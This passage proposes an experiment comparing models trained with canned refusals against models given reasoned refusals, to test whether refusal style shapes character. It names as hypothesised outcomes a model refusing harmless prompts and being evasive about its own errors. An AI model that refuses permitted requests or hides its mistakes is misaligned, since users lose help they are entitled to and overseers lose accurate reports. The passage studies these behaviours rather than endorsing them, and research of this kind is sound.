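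The two explanations predict different behavior outside of refusals. A researcher could train two models on the same prompts, one with canned refusals and the other with refusals that give reasons. The openings would vary equally in both sets, so that decoding could not explain any difference between the models. If canned refusals affect character, the first model should be more evasive about its own errors or quicker to send a distressed person elsewhere. If the models differed only in how many harmless prompts they refused, character would not be needed to explain the difference.
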